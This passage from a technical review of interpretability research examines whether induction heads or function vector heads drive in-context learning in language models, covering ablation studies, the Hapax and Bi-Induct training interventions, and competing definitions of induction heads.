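One hypothesis is that induction heads are an early version of function vector heads, and that function vector heads replace them because they are better at few-shot tasks. In support of this, induction heads appear earlier in training, and removing many of them from a trained model can have little effect on few-shot accuracy. But some function vector heads never had high induction scores, so induction can't be a necessary stage for every head. Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function vector heads still develop.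 In a related experiment, Şahin and colleagues discouraged copying during training, and function vector heads still developed and mattered for abstractive tasks.

The alternative conjecture is that these heads combine induction with something else. If a head starts attending to other useful tokens, its induction score can fall even if it still performs induction. Yin and Steinhardt object that removing function vector heads without significant induction scores still hurts performance a lot. Their exclusion rule weakens this objection because it spared only the heads with the top 2% of induction scores. A typical function vector head at the 90th or 95th percentile would still have been removed, and it could be doing some induction.

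Kapl and colleagues also found that function vector heads emerge later than induction heads. In their depth-grown model, six of the 12 strongest function vector heads descended from two heads in one early layer, while most of the strongest induction heads descended from two heads in a different layer. So the best function vector heads don't have to come from the best induction heads, though the function vector heads' ancestors might have performed some induction earlier in training.

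### Is the comparison fair?

The exclusion rule could protect the heads that Olsson and colleagues had in mind. A fuzzy induction head might have only a moderately high induction score on random tokens but a high function vector score on real tasks. The rule would spare it when removing induction heads, and its contribution would then count in favour of function vector heads. Ablation shows that heads with both properties matter, but not which property makes them useful.

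This problem doesn't affect the strongest literal induction heads much. In the seven models where the top 2% sets did not overlap, removing the top 2% of induction heads is the same experiment with or without exclusion. Exclusion changes the results only when more heads are removed, and the heads it leaves in place rank lower for induction. So Yin and Steinhardt's conclusion is more secure for literal induction than for fuzzy induction.

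The selection method also favours function vector heads. A head counts as a function vector head if it helps a model give correct answers on few-shot tasks, so we should expect it to help on other few-shot tasks too. Using separate tasks for the final test reduces this advantage but doesn't eliminate it. A head counts as an induction head based on its attention to random tokens, which is a much less direct sign of usefulness. Removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads, and this result is therefore more informative than the large damage from removing function vector heads.

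Induction heads might also help indirectly, by passing information to function vector heads in later layers. If function vector heads depended heavily on this information, removing induction heads should have hurt few-shot accuracy too. In larger models it hardly did, which counts against a strong dependence. However, other heads may have compensated. *Redundant Attention Heads in Large Language Models For In Context Learning*, a forum post, describes an experiment in which Llama-3-8B had to infer the rule *y* = 2*x* + 3 from pairs of numbers. Removing every attention head in layers 10 and 11 barely changed the answer, and heads in layer 13 became very active. This is one task in one model, but it shows that a model can compensate for the loss of many heads.

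The few-shot tests by Kapl and colleagues could also miss an indirect contribution because they replaced the heads' outputs only at the end of the prompt and while the model generated its answer. An induction head could still process the examples earlier in the prompt as usual, and later heads could use the results. This limitation doesn't apply to their measurements of loss on ordinary text, for which they replaced the outputs at every position.

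The two mechanisms may not be alternatives. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied "off-by-one addition", in which the examples show sums that are all one too high, such as 2 + 2 = 5. They found a circuit structured like that of induction, but instead of copying a token, several heads work in parallel, each writing a different part of a "+1" function. The model uses the same mechanism for other tasks, including addition in base 8. These heads resemble function vector heads in what they write and induction heads in how they fit into the circuit, so crediting one kind over the other is somewhat arbitrary.

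### Why other studies found large effects

Yin and Steinhardt classify 16 of their 19 evaluation tasks as abstractive and three as extractive. Literal copying can't solve most of the abstractive tasks, which include translating English words into German and naming a person's occupation. An average over all 19 tasks is therefore a poor measure of how much induction heads help when the answer is available to copy.

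Crosbie and Shutova, who found large effects, tested only tasks in which the model had to choose one of the labels in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that earlier studies found such effects because they attributed the effects of function vector heads to induction heads. This probably explains some of the discrepancy, but very few heads would have to produce a large effect. The smallest set of heads that Crosbie and Shutova removed from Llama-3-8B had about ten. If the overlap was similar to the 0% to 15% that Yin and Steinhardt found, at most one or two of those ten would have been function vector heads. The difference in tasks is a more likely explanation, though the models were different too.

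Both findings can therefore be right. Induction heads can be important for choosing among labels in the prompt but contribute little when the model has to infer a relationship and recall the answer from its weights. Most of the few-shot tasks Yin and Steinhardt tested are of the second kind, and on those the majority claim fails for literal induction heads.

### Recognising the labels and choosing one

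Yang and colleagues looked for their task-recognition and task-learning heads in six models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, using classification tasks with eight examples. Each label corresponds to a direction in the residual stream that raises its logit. A head's task-recognition score measures how much of its output lies along any combination of these directions, and its task-learning score measures how much that part favours the correct label:

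$$\text{TR}(h) = \lVert \text{Proj}_{Y}\, a_h \rVert \qquad\qquad \text{TL}(h) = \frac{\text{mean}_{y' \ne y^*}\; a_h \cdot (w_{y^*} - w_{y'})}{\lVert \text{Proj}_{Y}\, a_h \rVert}$$

Here $a_h$ is the head's output, $w_y$ is the direction for label *y*, $y^*$ is the correct label, and $\text{Proj}_Y$ keeps only the part of the output that lies along the label directions.

In Llama-3-8B, nearly 100% of answers were one of the task's labels. Removing the top 3% of recognition heads reduced that share to about 20%. Removing the same number of learning heads reduced it by only about 10% but lowered accuracy by about 30%. The recognition heads attended more to the labels in the examples, while the learning heads attended more to the query.

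Removing induction heads had much the same effect as removing recognition heads. On average, the top 10% of induction heads ranked in about the top 20% for recognition but only around the middle for learning. This is why they think induction heads work mainly through recognition.

The learning score may exaggerate the contrast, because it divides by the recognition score. Suppose two labels have directions at right angles, each of length 1. Head A adds 10 to the correct label and 8 to the wrong one, and head B adds 1 to the correct label and nothing to the wrong one. Head A widens the gap between the labels by 2 and head B by only 1, but head A's learning score is 0.16 and head B's is 1. An induction head that strongly promotes every label in the prompt would therefore rank low for learning even if it favoured the correct one by a large amount.

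Another experiment is hard to reconcile with the view that induction heads work mainly as recognition heads. Yang and colleagues found that removing recognition heads had little effect when the labels were replaced with arbitrary tokens such as "0" and "1". If that view were right, removing induction heads should also matter less with arbitrary labels. But when Crosbie and Shutova removed induction heads in a hate-speech detection task, performance suffered seriously only when the labels were arbitrary.

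Yang and colleagues also tested whether the heads' outputs could replace examples, as a function vector does. On classification tasks without examples, adding the recognition heads' outputs raised accuracy to the level the model reached with examples, while adding the learning heads' outputs helped less. When the model was asked to write short positive or negative film reviews, a task with no fixed set of answers, the learning heads' outputs improved the reviews most and the recognition heads' outputs were much less useful.

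## Training models to copy less or more

Removing heads from a trained model shows which heads it uses, but not which heads it needed during training. An induction head might help other abilities develop and then become unnecessary, in which case removing it after training would do little damage. Yin and Steinhardt's results leave this possibility open, because many of the function vector heads they found started as induction heads.

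Şahin and colleagues cite a precedent for this kind of dependence in an earlier study of masked language models, which fill in blanks instead of continuing a text. Those models had to develop an attention pattern that follows sentence structure before they could acquire other grammatical abilities. If induction heads are a prerequisite in the same way, abstractive tasks would depend on the phase change, even if a trained model no longer needs induction heads to perform them. Testing this means changing the training so that few induction heads form and seeing what else the model learns.

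### Removing the reward for copying

It is hard to stop a model from learning to copy. When Şahin and colleagues penalised the prefix-matching pattern on random sequences, the model still used it on natural text. When they applied the penalty on the training text, prefix-matching scores fell, but the model could still copy random sequences because it had learned to get the same information from a neighbouring position. They also tried resetting any head whose score passed 0.3, but a model with 160 million parameters then developed about three times as many induction heads as usual.

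They therefore changed what the model was trained to predict. Their method, Hapax, is named after *hapax legomenon*, the term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The model still reads the whole text, but some tokens don't count towards the loss. A token is left out if it and the token before it have already appeared together, in the same order, earlier in the context:

$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \ \text{for some } i < j \,\}$$

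Here $x_j$ is the token at position *j*, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of positions left out. In "the old man and the old dog", with each word as one token, the second "old" is left out because "the old" has occurred before. The second "the" counts because "and the" is a new pair. "Dog" also counts, although an induction head would have predicted "man".

The last case shows that Hapax not only stops rewarding induction but also trains the model to avoid copying. A token counts towards the loss only if it has never followed the preceding token before, so a literal induction head's prediction is always wrong on the tokens that count. This probably explains why the model's accuracy at repeating passages from Wikipedia fell during training.

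Şahin and colleagues trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with Hapax. Hapax left out 13.2 billion of these tokens (31.7%). Some of those left out would have been easy to predict without copying, such as the "the" in a second "of the", so Hapax also removes some training on common phrases.

### How much copying remained

To test copying, Şahin and colleagues showed the models 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 again, and checked whether the models predicted the 25th. The Hapax model's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's at the end of training.

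This was not simply because the model had fewer tokens to learn from. In a control run, Şahin and colleagues left out the same number of tokens from each text but chose them at random. After 5,000 training steps, about a quarter of the full run, the results were:

| Training | Accuracy on random repetition | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% | 2.67 nats |
| Random tokens left out | 93.5% | 2.70 nats |
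| Hapax | 13.3% | 3.76 nats |

The Hapax model's loss is 1.09 nats higher than the ordinary model's, so it gives the correct token only about a third as much probability on average. Its copying was at 14% of the ordinary model's level at this point but recovered to about a third by the end, even though the training discouraged copying.

The ordinary model had 12 heads, out of 128, whose prefix-matching scores exceeded 0.8 at some point in training. The Hapax model had one, and its score rose gradually over 1,800 steps instead of jumping. The heads in the Hapax model that still matched prefixes often failed to copy. Six of the ten with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the probability of the correct token, so they are not induction heads by the usual definition. In the ordinary model, two of the top ten lowered it.

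Şahin and colleagues suspected that previous-token heads were partly responsible for the prefix matching that survived, since models also need these heads for other purposes, such as joining the pieces of a word. They took the output of a layer with such heads from a partly trained model and inserted it into an untrained one. The highest prefix-matching score in the untrained model rose from 0.076 to 0.122. That is still low, but the heads that responded most were among those that later became the strongest prefix matchers. Some heads therefore seem to start with a slight tendency to match prefixes, which appears once they receive information about the previous token.

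The Hapax model did much worse on extractive tasks. Accuracy at choosing the first of three listed words fell from 94.9% to 19.1%, and accuracy at picking out a person's name from a sentence fell from 72.0% to 19.9%. Among the extractive tasks with a statistically significant difference, it did worse on all but one.

### Abstractive tasks without the phase change

If abstractive learning depended on the phase change, it should have suffered too. Şahin and colleagues gave both models the 34 abstractive tasks on which they had measured label leakage, again with ordinary examples and with examples that exclude the query's answer:

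| Tasks | Ordinary model | Hapax model | Ordinary model, answer excluded | Hapax model, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing or counting letters (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translating words (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Judging sentences (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
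| All (34) | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

With ordinary examples, the Hapax model did almost as well as the ordinary model. It did better when the examples excluded the answer, beating the ordinary model on 26 of the 28 tasks where the two differed significantly.

This exaggerates how well the Hapax model had learned the tasks. Excluding the answer from the examples creates the situation Hapax trains for, in which whatever followed the earlier colons is wrong. Suppose the task is to label film reviews as positive or negative, and all five examples are negative. A model that avoids repeating labels could answer "positive" regardless of the review. Ordinary examples have the opposite bias, because they often contain the correct label and so penalise a model that avoids repetition.

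The fairest comparison is on the translation tasks and the tasks on word forms and meanings, where excluding the answer makes little difference because answers rarely repeat. The Hapax model did better than the ordinary model on both groups. It formed 78.2% of past tenses correctly, compared with 55.3% for the ordinary model, and also did better on plurals. It may have an advantage because it is less likely to repeat an earlier answer, but the result still shows that it could learn these tasks with far less copying. The exceptions included writing a word in capitals, where the Hapax model was clearly worse (59.0% against 78.2%), whether or not the examples excluded the answer.

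The timing also counts against the prerequisite idea. In two additional pairs of training runs, the ordinary models' token-loss difference peaked at about step 1,600. With the answer excluded, both kinds of model stayed below 3% accuracy on the abstractive tasks until step 3,000, and then improved together. Abstractive learning came after the phase change in the ordinary models, which is consistent with depending on it, but it began at about the same time in the Hapax models, which had no phase change.

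Hapax could still reward some copying through nearly identical tokens, such as "National" with and without a space in front. Şahin and colleagues therefore trained a stricter version that also leaves out pairs whose tokens have similar embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. This rule removed 52.5% of tokens from the loss and reduced accuracy on random repetition by 89%.

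The stricter model did much worse on abstractive tasks, averaging 10.9% with ordinary examples and 12.8% with the answer excluded. The cause is unclear. The remaining copying may have been helping, but the model was also trained to predict less than half of its text, and the random control matched only the milder rule. The stricter model still named 29.1% of capitals correctly, against 29.6% for the ordinary model, and it was the best of the three at translation, with 7.9%.

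A larger pair of models, with 2.8 billion parameters and 52.4 billion training tokens, gave results similar to the main experiment's. With ordinary examples, the Hapax model averaged 25.2% and the ordinary model 23.0%. When the examples excluded the correct answer, the averages were 30.3% and 18.4%. The second gap may be misleading, though. On the film-review task, the Hapax model scored 86.7% when the examples excluded the correct label but only 28.8% when they didn't, which looks more like avoiding repetition than judging reviews.

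### What the jump in the token-loss difference measures

Hapax eliminated the jump in the token-loss difference. In the two additional runs, the difference rose to 0.45 nats in the ordinary models and then settled at 0.42. In the Hapax models, it stayed near zero until about step 1,800 and then fell below zero. By this measure, the Hapax models had no in-context learning, even as they got better at abstractive tasks.

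Şahin and colleagues then recomputed the measure using only texts in which neither the 50th nor the 500th token completed a repeated pair. The sudden jump disappeared from the ordinary model's curve as well. The gradual improvement that remained was about as large in the ordinary model as in the Hapax model, or slightly smaller.

This is good evidence that the original jump came mainly from tokens that copying can predict. It supports part of Olsson and colleagues' case, because if in-context learning means the token-loss difference, literal copying could well account for most of it. The result also means that a sudden rise in this difference shows that the model has learned to copy, but is a poor guide to other kinds of in-context learning, such as inferring a task from examples.

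The recomputed curve has its own bias, because it selects tokens by how the text turned out. On the remaining tokens, a literal induction head's prediction is always wrong, as it was for "dog". A context of 500 tokens also contains more misleading matches than one of 50. Learning induction should therefore worsen the ordinary model's recomputed score, which could hide a simultaneous improvement in some other ability. Consistent with this, the Hapax model had lower loss than the ordinary model at both positions. The missing jump is therefore stronger evidence about copying than about anything else that might have changed during the phase change.

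A correct prediction on a repeated pair is not always evidence of induction, because name-mover heads and memorised phrases can also produce the right token. The recomputed measure separates tokens by whether copying would predict them correctly, so it does not identify the mechanism the model used.

### Turning induction up and down

Hapax chooses tokens with a fixed rule. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, chose them by measuring how a model's heads respond to each token. They used the same kind of small model as Hoogland and colleagues, which has 16 attention heads. For each head *C* and each token *y* in a context *x*, they estimated a quantity called the susceptibility:

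$$\chi^{C}_{xy} = -\,\text{Cov}\big[\,L(w)-L(w^*),\ \ell_{xy}(w)-L(w)\,\big]$$

Here $w^*$ stands for the trained weights, and *w* for versions in which only head *C* is slightly altered. *L* is the average loss, and $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that token. The susceptibility is negative if alterations that raise the average loss tend to raise this token's loss even more. Each token has 16 susceptibilities, one per head.

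One principal component of the values tracked induction. Tokens in repeated sequences, such as rare biological terms from their second appearance onward, were at one end of it. Wang and Murfet then retrained the model with different weights on the loss for these tokens. A weight of 0 removed them from training, 1 left training unchanged, and 2 or 4 made them count more. They trained four models at each setting.

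The number and strength of the induction heads rose with the weight. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With higher weights, they formed earlier and reached higher prefix-matching scores. The ordinary models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. Hapax chooses tokens in quite a different way but has the same effect, and together the two results are strong evidence that repetition in the training text drives the formation of induction heads.

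Re-weighting raised the loss on ordinary text, most of all in the model trained without the induction tokens. For most settings, the loss curves separated at about the time when induction heads normally form. Suppressing induction also changed how the heads responded to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets, so the intervention did not affect induction alone. Wang and Murfet did not test few-shot tasks, and a model this small would probably have failed them anyway. Their experiment therefore shows what controls the formation of induction heads, but not what else depends on them.

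### Adding text to copy

If few-shot learning were limited mainly by induction heads, training a model more on induction should improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025) tested this in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* with Bi-Induct, which inserts short copying exercises into the training text. Each exercise has 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. One version repeats the tokens in the same order, another reverses them, and a third chooses between the two at random with equal odds each time.

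At the start of training, half of the natural texts followed an exercise, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. Sabry and Belz trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters and compared them with models trained on natural text alone with the same amount of computation.

The exercises strengthened induction in the smaller models but not in the largest. Sabry and Belz took the best head in each layer and counted how many of these heads showed induction. Compared with the natural-text model of the same size, the best Bi-Induct model had more such heads at the smallest size (5 against 3) and the middle size (8 against 7), but fewer at the largest (6 against 12). The largest natural-text model also had higher scores in the early layers. Sabry and Belz nevertheless say that the method reliably increases induction activity, which fits the two smaller sizes better than the largest.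 They measured the heads only at the end of training, so when they describe induction as emerging "earlier", they mean in a lower layer, not at an earlier training step.

Few-shot performance did not improve consistently. On 14 standard benchmarks, every Bi-Induct model was within a point of the natural-text model of the same size. This comparison had little chance of finding a difference, since the models were close to guessing on several of the benchmarks. The largest natural-text model, for instance, scored 27.7% on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%. A set of 19 simpler tasks with ten examples each separated the models better:

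| Model size | Natural text only | Same-order exercises | Reversed exercises | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 5.3% | 4.1% | 3.8% | 5.2% |
| 0.5 billion | 9.6% | 7.8% | 8.4% | 10.4% |
| 1 billion | 20.0% | 15.2% | 14.7% | 14.9% |

The largest natural-text model chose the first of three words correctly 69.4% of the time, against 52.4% for the model trained with same-order exercises. This is unexpected because ten of the 19 tasks, including this one, are extractive, and practice at copying should help with them. Copying random tokens may be too different from finding the right word in a list. The exercises also did not produce more induction heads in the largest models, so the poor results are little evidence of what stronger induction would do at that size.

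The exercises replaced natural text, which probably made the Bi-Induct models worse in general. Their perplexity on held-out text was higher at every size. In the smallest models it was 25.8 with same-order exercises and 21.8 without, and in the largest it was 14.9 and 14.1. Sabry and Belz acknowledge that the loss of natural text may explain some of the difference in few-shot performance. A fairer control would have inserted the same amount of random text with nothing to copy.

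In Aoyama and colleagues' models, too, forming induction heads earlier did not always improve the final loss. The relationship between when the heads emerged and the final loss was non-monotonic.

### Which models rely on their induction heads?

Sabry and Belz also removed the heads with the highest induction scores, and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random heads. The table gives the percentage change in each model's average score on the 19 tasks, with the change for random heads in brackets:

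| Training | 0.13 billion | 0.5 billion | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −22.6% (+17.0%) | −14.6% (−4.2%) | −19.5% (−4.0%) |
| Same-order exercises | −4.9% (+7.3%) | −10.3% (+3.8%) | −14.5% (−2.6%) |
| Reversed exercises | −5.3% (+5.3%) | −8.3% (−1.2%) | −12.9% (+0.7%) |
| Both | −19.2% (0.0%) | −12.5% (0.0%) | −8.7% (−4.0%) |

At every model size, removing induction heads did the most damage to the models trained on natural text. Sabry and Belz conclude that natural text produces a few induction heads that the model depends on, while the exercises produce induction that is spread over more heads and partly redundant. More generally, they argue that making a mechanism appear is different from making a model depend on it.

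The general lesson is better supported than the explanation. The percentages are relative to low scores, so the 22.6% drop in the smallest model is only about 1.2 percentage points. Removing random heads from the same model raised its score by 0.9 points, which suggests a lot of noise. Subtracting the effect of removing random heads also changes the pattern in the middle-sized models, where the natural-text model then loses about 10% and the model with same-order exercises loses about 14%.

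The choice of heads may matter too. Sabry and Belz describe removing the top 2% of heads in each layer, but their models have only 12 to 24 heads per layer, so they removed one head from every layer. In the largest models, this meant 30 heads. By their count, 12 of the 30 showed induction in the natural-text model, compared with 6 in the model trained with same-order exercises. Removal may have harmed the natural-text model more partly because it lost twice as many induction heads.

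Even after this loss, the largest natural-text model would score about 16.1%, higher than any intact Bi-Induct model of the same size. Most of its few-shot performance on these tasks therefore either came from something other than the removed heads or survived because other heads compensated.

### What is left of the prerequisite claim

Hapax weakens the claim that a model must abruptly form many strong induction heads before it can learn abstractive tasks. The Hapax models did not go through this transition, but they still learned to form past tenses, name capitals and translate words about as well as ordinary models, or better. They also developed function vector heads, so these heads do not need the transition either.

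These results strengthen the claim that induction heads are responsible for copying. When training discouraged induction, models became much worse at repeating sequences and at extractive tasks, and the jump in the token-loss difference disappeared. The results do not contradict Crosbie and Shutova's finding that induction heads help large models choose among labels in the prompt.

A weaker form of the prerequisite claim could still be true, because the Hapax models kept about a third of the ordinary model's ability to copy random sequences, and one head with a high prefix-matching score. In Singh and colleagues' toy model, one induction head alone could reach about 98% accuracy, so a few heads might be enough to help other abilities develop. The stricter version of Hapax left very little copying, which makes the weaker claim less likely for tasks such as naming capitals. But its average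 performance was poor, so the claim could still hold for other tasks.

Fuzzy induction is an even larger gap in the experiment, which bears far more on literal induction. Hapax stops rewarding exact repeats, but a model can still reduce its loss by matching words with related meanings. The stricter version goes further, but it compares only input embeddings, where the closest neighbours are often variant spellings. Olsson and colleagues meant resemblances that later layers compute from context. Şahin and colleagues also found that heads which copy the meaning of whole words were about as strong in the Hapax model as in the ordinary one.

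The results come from few runs and small models. The main comparison uses one run per method. Two additional pairs of runs gave similar results, with eight or nine heads scoring above 0.8 in the ordinary models and one or two in the Hapax models, but Şahin and colleagues trained them on different hardware and at a different numerical precision. Accuracy was also low, especially at translation, where the difference between 4.3% and 6.1% is about two words in every hundred. Both models did better on most tasks with five examples than with one, so they were using their prompts. However, abilities that appear only in much larger models may develop differently.

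Even if a model can learn an ability without induction heads, it may still learn it through them in ordinary training. The two kinds of model seem to have reached different solutions. Removing the two strongest previous-token heads brought the ordinary model's accuracy close to zero, but the Hapax model lost less accuracy and the stricter version lost less still. Ordinary training may therefore build other in-context abilities on parts of the induction circuit because those parts are already there.

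## How the definition of an induction head changes the answer

Hapax and most of the removal experiments tested heads that copy literal repeats. The claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning also relies on heads that match similar rather than identical text, and Olsson and colleagues' direct evidence for these is three heads from a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. Later studies found other heads that behave somewhat like induction heads, but used different tests and gave the heads different names. Whether the claim holds depends partly on which of these heads count as induction heads.

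### Three heads from a large model

| Head | Layer | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 21 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 7 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Category matching | 8 or 26 (the paper gives both) | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The first head behaves as the textbook rule predicts. When the opening of Harry Potter appears twice, the head repeats names such as "Dursley" and then whole sentences.

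Olsson and colleagues tested the second head on the sentence "This is the largest temple that I've ever seen" in English, then French, then German. At each word of a translation, the head attends to the earlier word whose meaning comes next. Its attention doesn't move through the earlier text in order, because the three languages order their words differently. The head helps on balance, but it doesn't always directly raise the logit of the right word. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers have to process its output first.

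That could also explain its low copying score. A head that raised every token in the test text equally would score close to −1, so a score of 0.20 still indicates copying, but much less than in the other two heads.

The prompts for the third head contained lines such as "April frog: 0", "June grape: 1", "purple frog: 2" and "blue pear: 3". The label depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At each colon, the head puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct kind, compared with about 25% if it spread its attention evenly over the lines. For "January bird", it attends mainly to "April fish", which shares both categories but no words, rather than to "grey bird", which shares a word.

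All three count as induction heads because they pass the test on random tokens, and the definition doesn't limit what else a head may do. Olsson and colleagues suggest two reasons why one head might both copy and match abstractly. Copying could be a special case of a more general rule, as translating English into English is copying. Or the head might compare whatever information earlier layers supply, which is sometimes a token's identity and sometimes its meaning.

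Olsson and colleagues chose these examples and call them anecdotal. The examples show that one head can do both jobs. Olsson and colleagues report finding many induction heads that translate, but they don't say what share of induction heads do so, and they didn't remove any of the three heads to see what the model would lose.

### Four definitions in use

Alexandre Variengien (2023), in *some common confusion about induction heads*, points out that Anthropic defined the term in two ways, as a circuit in small models (Elhage and colleagues) and as a behaviour on random tokens (Olsson and colleagues). Writers often introduce the circuit and then say that induction heads may explain most in-context learning, which is a claim about heads that show the behaviour. Variengien says this leads many people to believe wrongly that researchers know how induction heads work in large models.

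The strictest definition identifies an induction head by its circuit. The head must get its keys from a previous-token head and match them against the current token. This definition may be too simple even for the standard example. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a second "Aunt" with "Sally". They broke the residual stream into features, which are directions that respond to recognisable properties, and calculated how much each pair of query and key features added to the attention score. The heads that carried "Sally" forward attended to names in general, and to names of aunts and uncles in particular.

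The researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature on "Sally" only within the attention calculation of 3% to 10% of the heads, and the model predicted common names for aunts instead. With "Aunt Mary Sue", they also found the literal match, between "Mary" and a feature for the token after "Mary". Literal matching is therefore only one of several comparisons that determine where these heads attend.

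Olsson and colleagues' test identifies induction heads by their behaviour on random tokens. Variengien objects that random text leaves a head almost nothing to use except repetition, so a head with a more complicated job might fall back on induction. In GPT-2 small, for example, four heads involved in choosing between two names rank in the top 10% for both prefix matching and copying. Two are name-mover heads, which produce the answer, and the other two act earlier and affect the name-movers through a third group of heads.

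The test can also miss heads. A reply under Variengien's post describes heads in GPT-2 small that depend heavily on distant context but have low induction scores. It is unknown whether these heads do some kind of induction on natural text.

Crosbie and Shutova identify induction heads by attention alone, using a prefix-matching score. They acknowledge that this score is a proxy, and that identifying a true induction head requires checking its mechanism. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) defends the same choice on the grounds that when Bansal and colleagues removed heads from lowest to highest copying score, the model's total copying fell almost linearly from the start. This suggests that nearly all heads copy a little, but not that every head with a high prefix-matching score copies what it attends to.

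*Copy Suppression* describes "anti-induction" heads, which find the token that followed the current one last time and make it less likely. The strongest in GPT-2 small is head 7 in layer 10, which also ranks first for suppressing names in the name task. A definition based only on attention would count such a head as an induction head. Removing it along with real induction heads would then hide some of the damage to copying, because removing an anti-induction head strengthens copying.

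The loosest definition extends the term by analogy to any head that continues a pattern by resemblance, whether or not it copies random tokens. The "fuzzy" rule in Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis suggests this definition, and several later papers use it to name new kinds of induction head.

### How many heads pass

Even researchers who agree on a definition have to decide how high a score is high enough. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) applied cut-offs for both prefix matching and copying to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to check whether heads that respond to a user's stated opinion were simply induction heads. None of the ten strongest opinion heads passed both tests, and only seven heads in the whole model did. For comparison, these are the numbers that other rules would select in a model with 1,024 heads:

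| Rule | Heads selected |
|---|---|
| Prefix matching and copying both above a cut-off, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7 |
| Top 1% for prefix matching | About 10 |
| Top 2% for prefix matching | About 20 |
| Top 3% for prefix matching | About 31 |
| Prefix-matching score of at least 0.3, in Llama-3-8B | About 31 |

The number of heads counted as induction heads can change a study's conclusion. In one of Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, Llama-3-8B had to distinguish pairs made of a vegetable and a vehicle from pairs made of a body part and an instrument. With ten examples, it was 99.4% accurate. Removing the top 1% of heads reduced accuracy to 94.9%, which suggests that induction heads hardly matter, but removing the top 3% reduced it to 67.2%. Removing random heads from the same layers lowered accuracy by less than two points in both cases.

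A percentage rule also selects the highest-scoring heads in models that have no real induction heads, such as ordinary one-layer models. A fixed cut-off avoids this problem, but the score depends on the length of the test text and how often it repeats. Requiring direct copying could exclude heads like Olsson and colleagues' translation head, whose output needs further processing.

### Semantic induction heads

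Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, looked for heads that connect related words. If a text has mentioned a pen used for writing, such a head attends to "pen" and makes "writing" more probable.

Their test takes two related words that have both appeared in the text. It checks whether the head attends mainly to one of them, then measures what share of the head's boost to words already in the text goes to the other. In InternLM2-1.8B, this share reached nearly 0.3 for links between verbs and their subjects or objects, compared with less than 0.1 for a baseline of unrelated words. For each of seven semantic relations, such as "part of" and "used for", between 5 and 15 heads stood out.

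The evidence that these heads matter is only correlational. Ren and colleagues trained a 20-layer model and found that some of the heads began to strengthen after 1,000 to 2,000 steps, around when the model learned to label pairs of words by category. They infer that the heads play a crucial role in in-context learning, but they didn't remove any to check. As with the phase change, something else could have caused both developments.

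The name also fits poorly, because Ren and colleagues' test doesn't require prefix matching or copying, even approximately. A head could pass by using an association memorised in training, for example by attending to "pen" wherever it appeared and always promoting "writing".

### Concept induction heads

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, have much stronger causal evidence. They looked for heads that copy whole words, even when the model splits a word into several tokens. For example, "waxwing" might be the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". The test works as follows:

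1. Build a prompt in which a list of random tokens is followed by a word such as "waxwing", and then repeat the random tokens.
2. Record a head's output just before the word should appear again.
3. Insert this output into a second prompt, whose first half has been replaced with other tokens, and add the word's first token, "w", at the end.
4. Measure how much more probable the second token, "ax", becomes.

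A head that copied only the next token would supply "w", which is already there. Raising the probability of "ax" suggests that the head carried the whole word. Feucht and colleagues score ordinary induction heads, which they call token induction heads, in a similar way, but they use random tokens and measure the probability of the next token.

The two scores were not correlated in any of the four models (about 7 or 8 billion parameters each), and the two sets of top-scoring heads had little overlap. Token induction heads attended to the next token, as expected, while concept induction heads attended to the end of the next word, where models tend to collect its meaning, and a few heads did both.

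Feucht and colleagues then removed each kind of head from Llama-2-7B. Removing concept induction heads made the model worse at translating words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy. When they removed token induction heads instead, the model could still translate but could no longer copy nonsense. With 32 token induction heads removed, it paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat. Two of the other models behaved similarly, but removing token induction heads from Pythia-6.9B gave less clear results.

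### Symbolic induction heads

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a pattern whose examples share no words with each other. A prompt might contain "cat pen cat" and "sun map sun", then "ice dog", which the model should complete with "ice". Under another rule, the second word repeats instead of the first. Llama-3-70B got 95% of such prompts right after two examples.

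The researchers propose that early heads label each word by its role in the pattern, that symbolic induction heads in the middle layers predict which role comes next, and that later heads retrieve the word with that role. To find the middle group, they used pairs of prompts with the same answer but different rules:

| Prompt | Rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| cat pen cat, … , ice dog | Repeat the first word | ice |
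| pen cat cat, … , dog ice | Repeat the second word | ice |

The researchers took a head's output at the end of the second prompt and inserted it into the first. The answer would stay the same if the head carried the word "ice", but change to "dog" if it carried the role "second word". Removing the heads with the largest effects quickly brought the probability of the correct answer to zero. When the researchers instead removed low-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost all the heads to get the same result. This difference is less surprising given that they had selected the high-scoring heads for their effect on this task.

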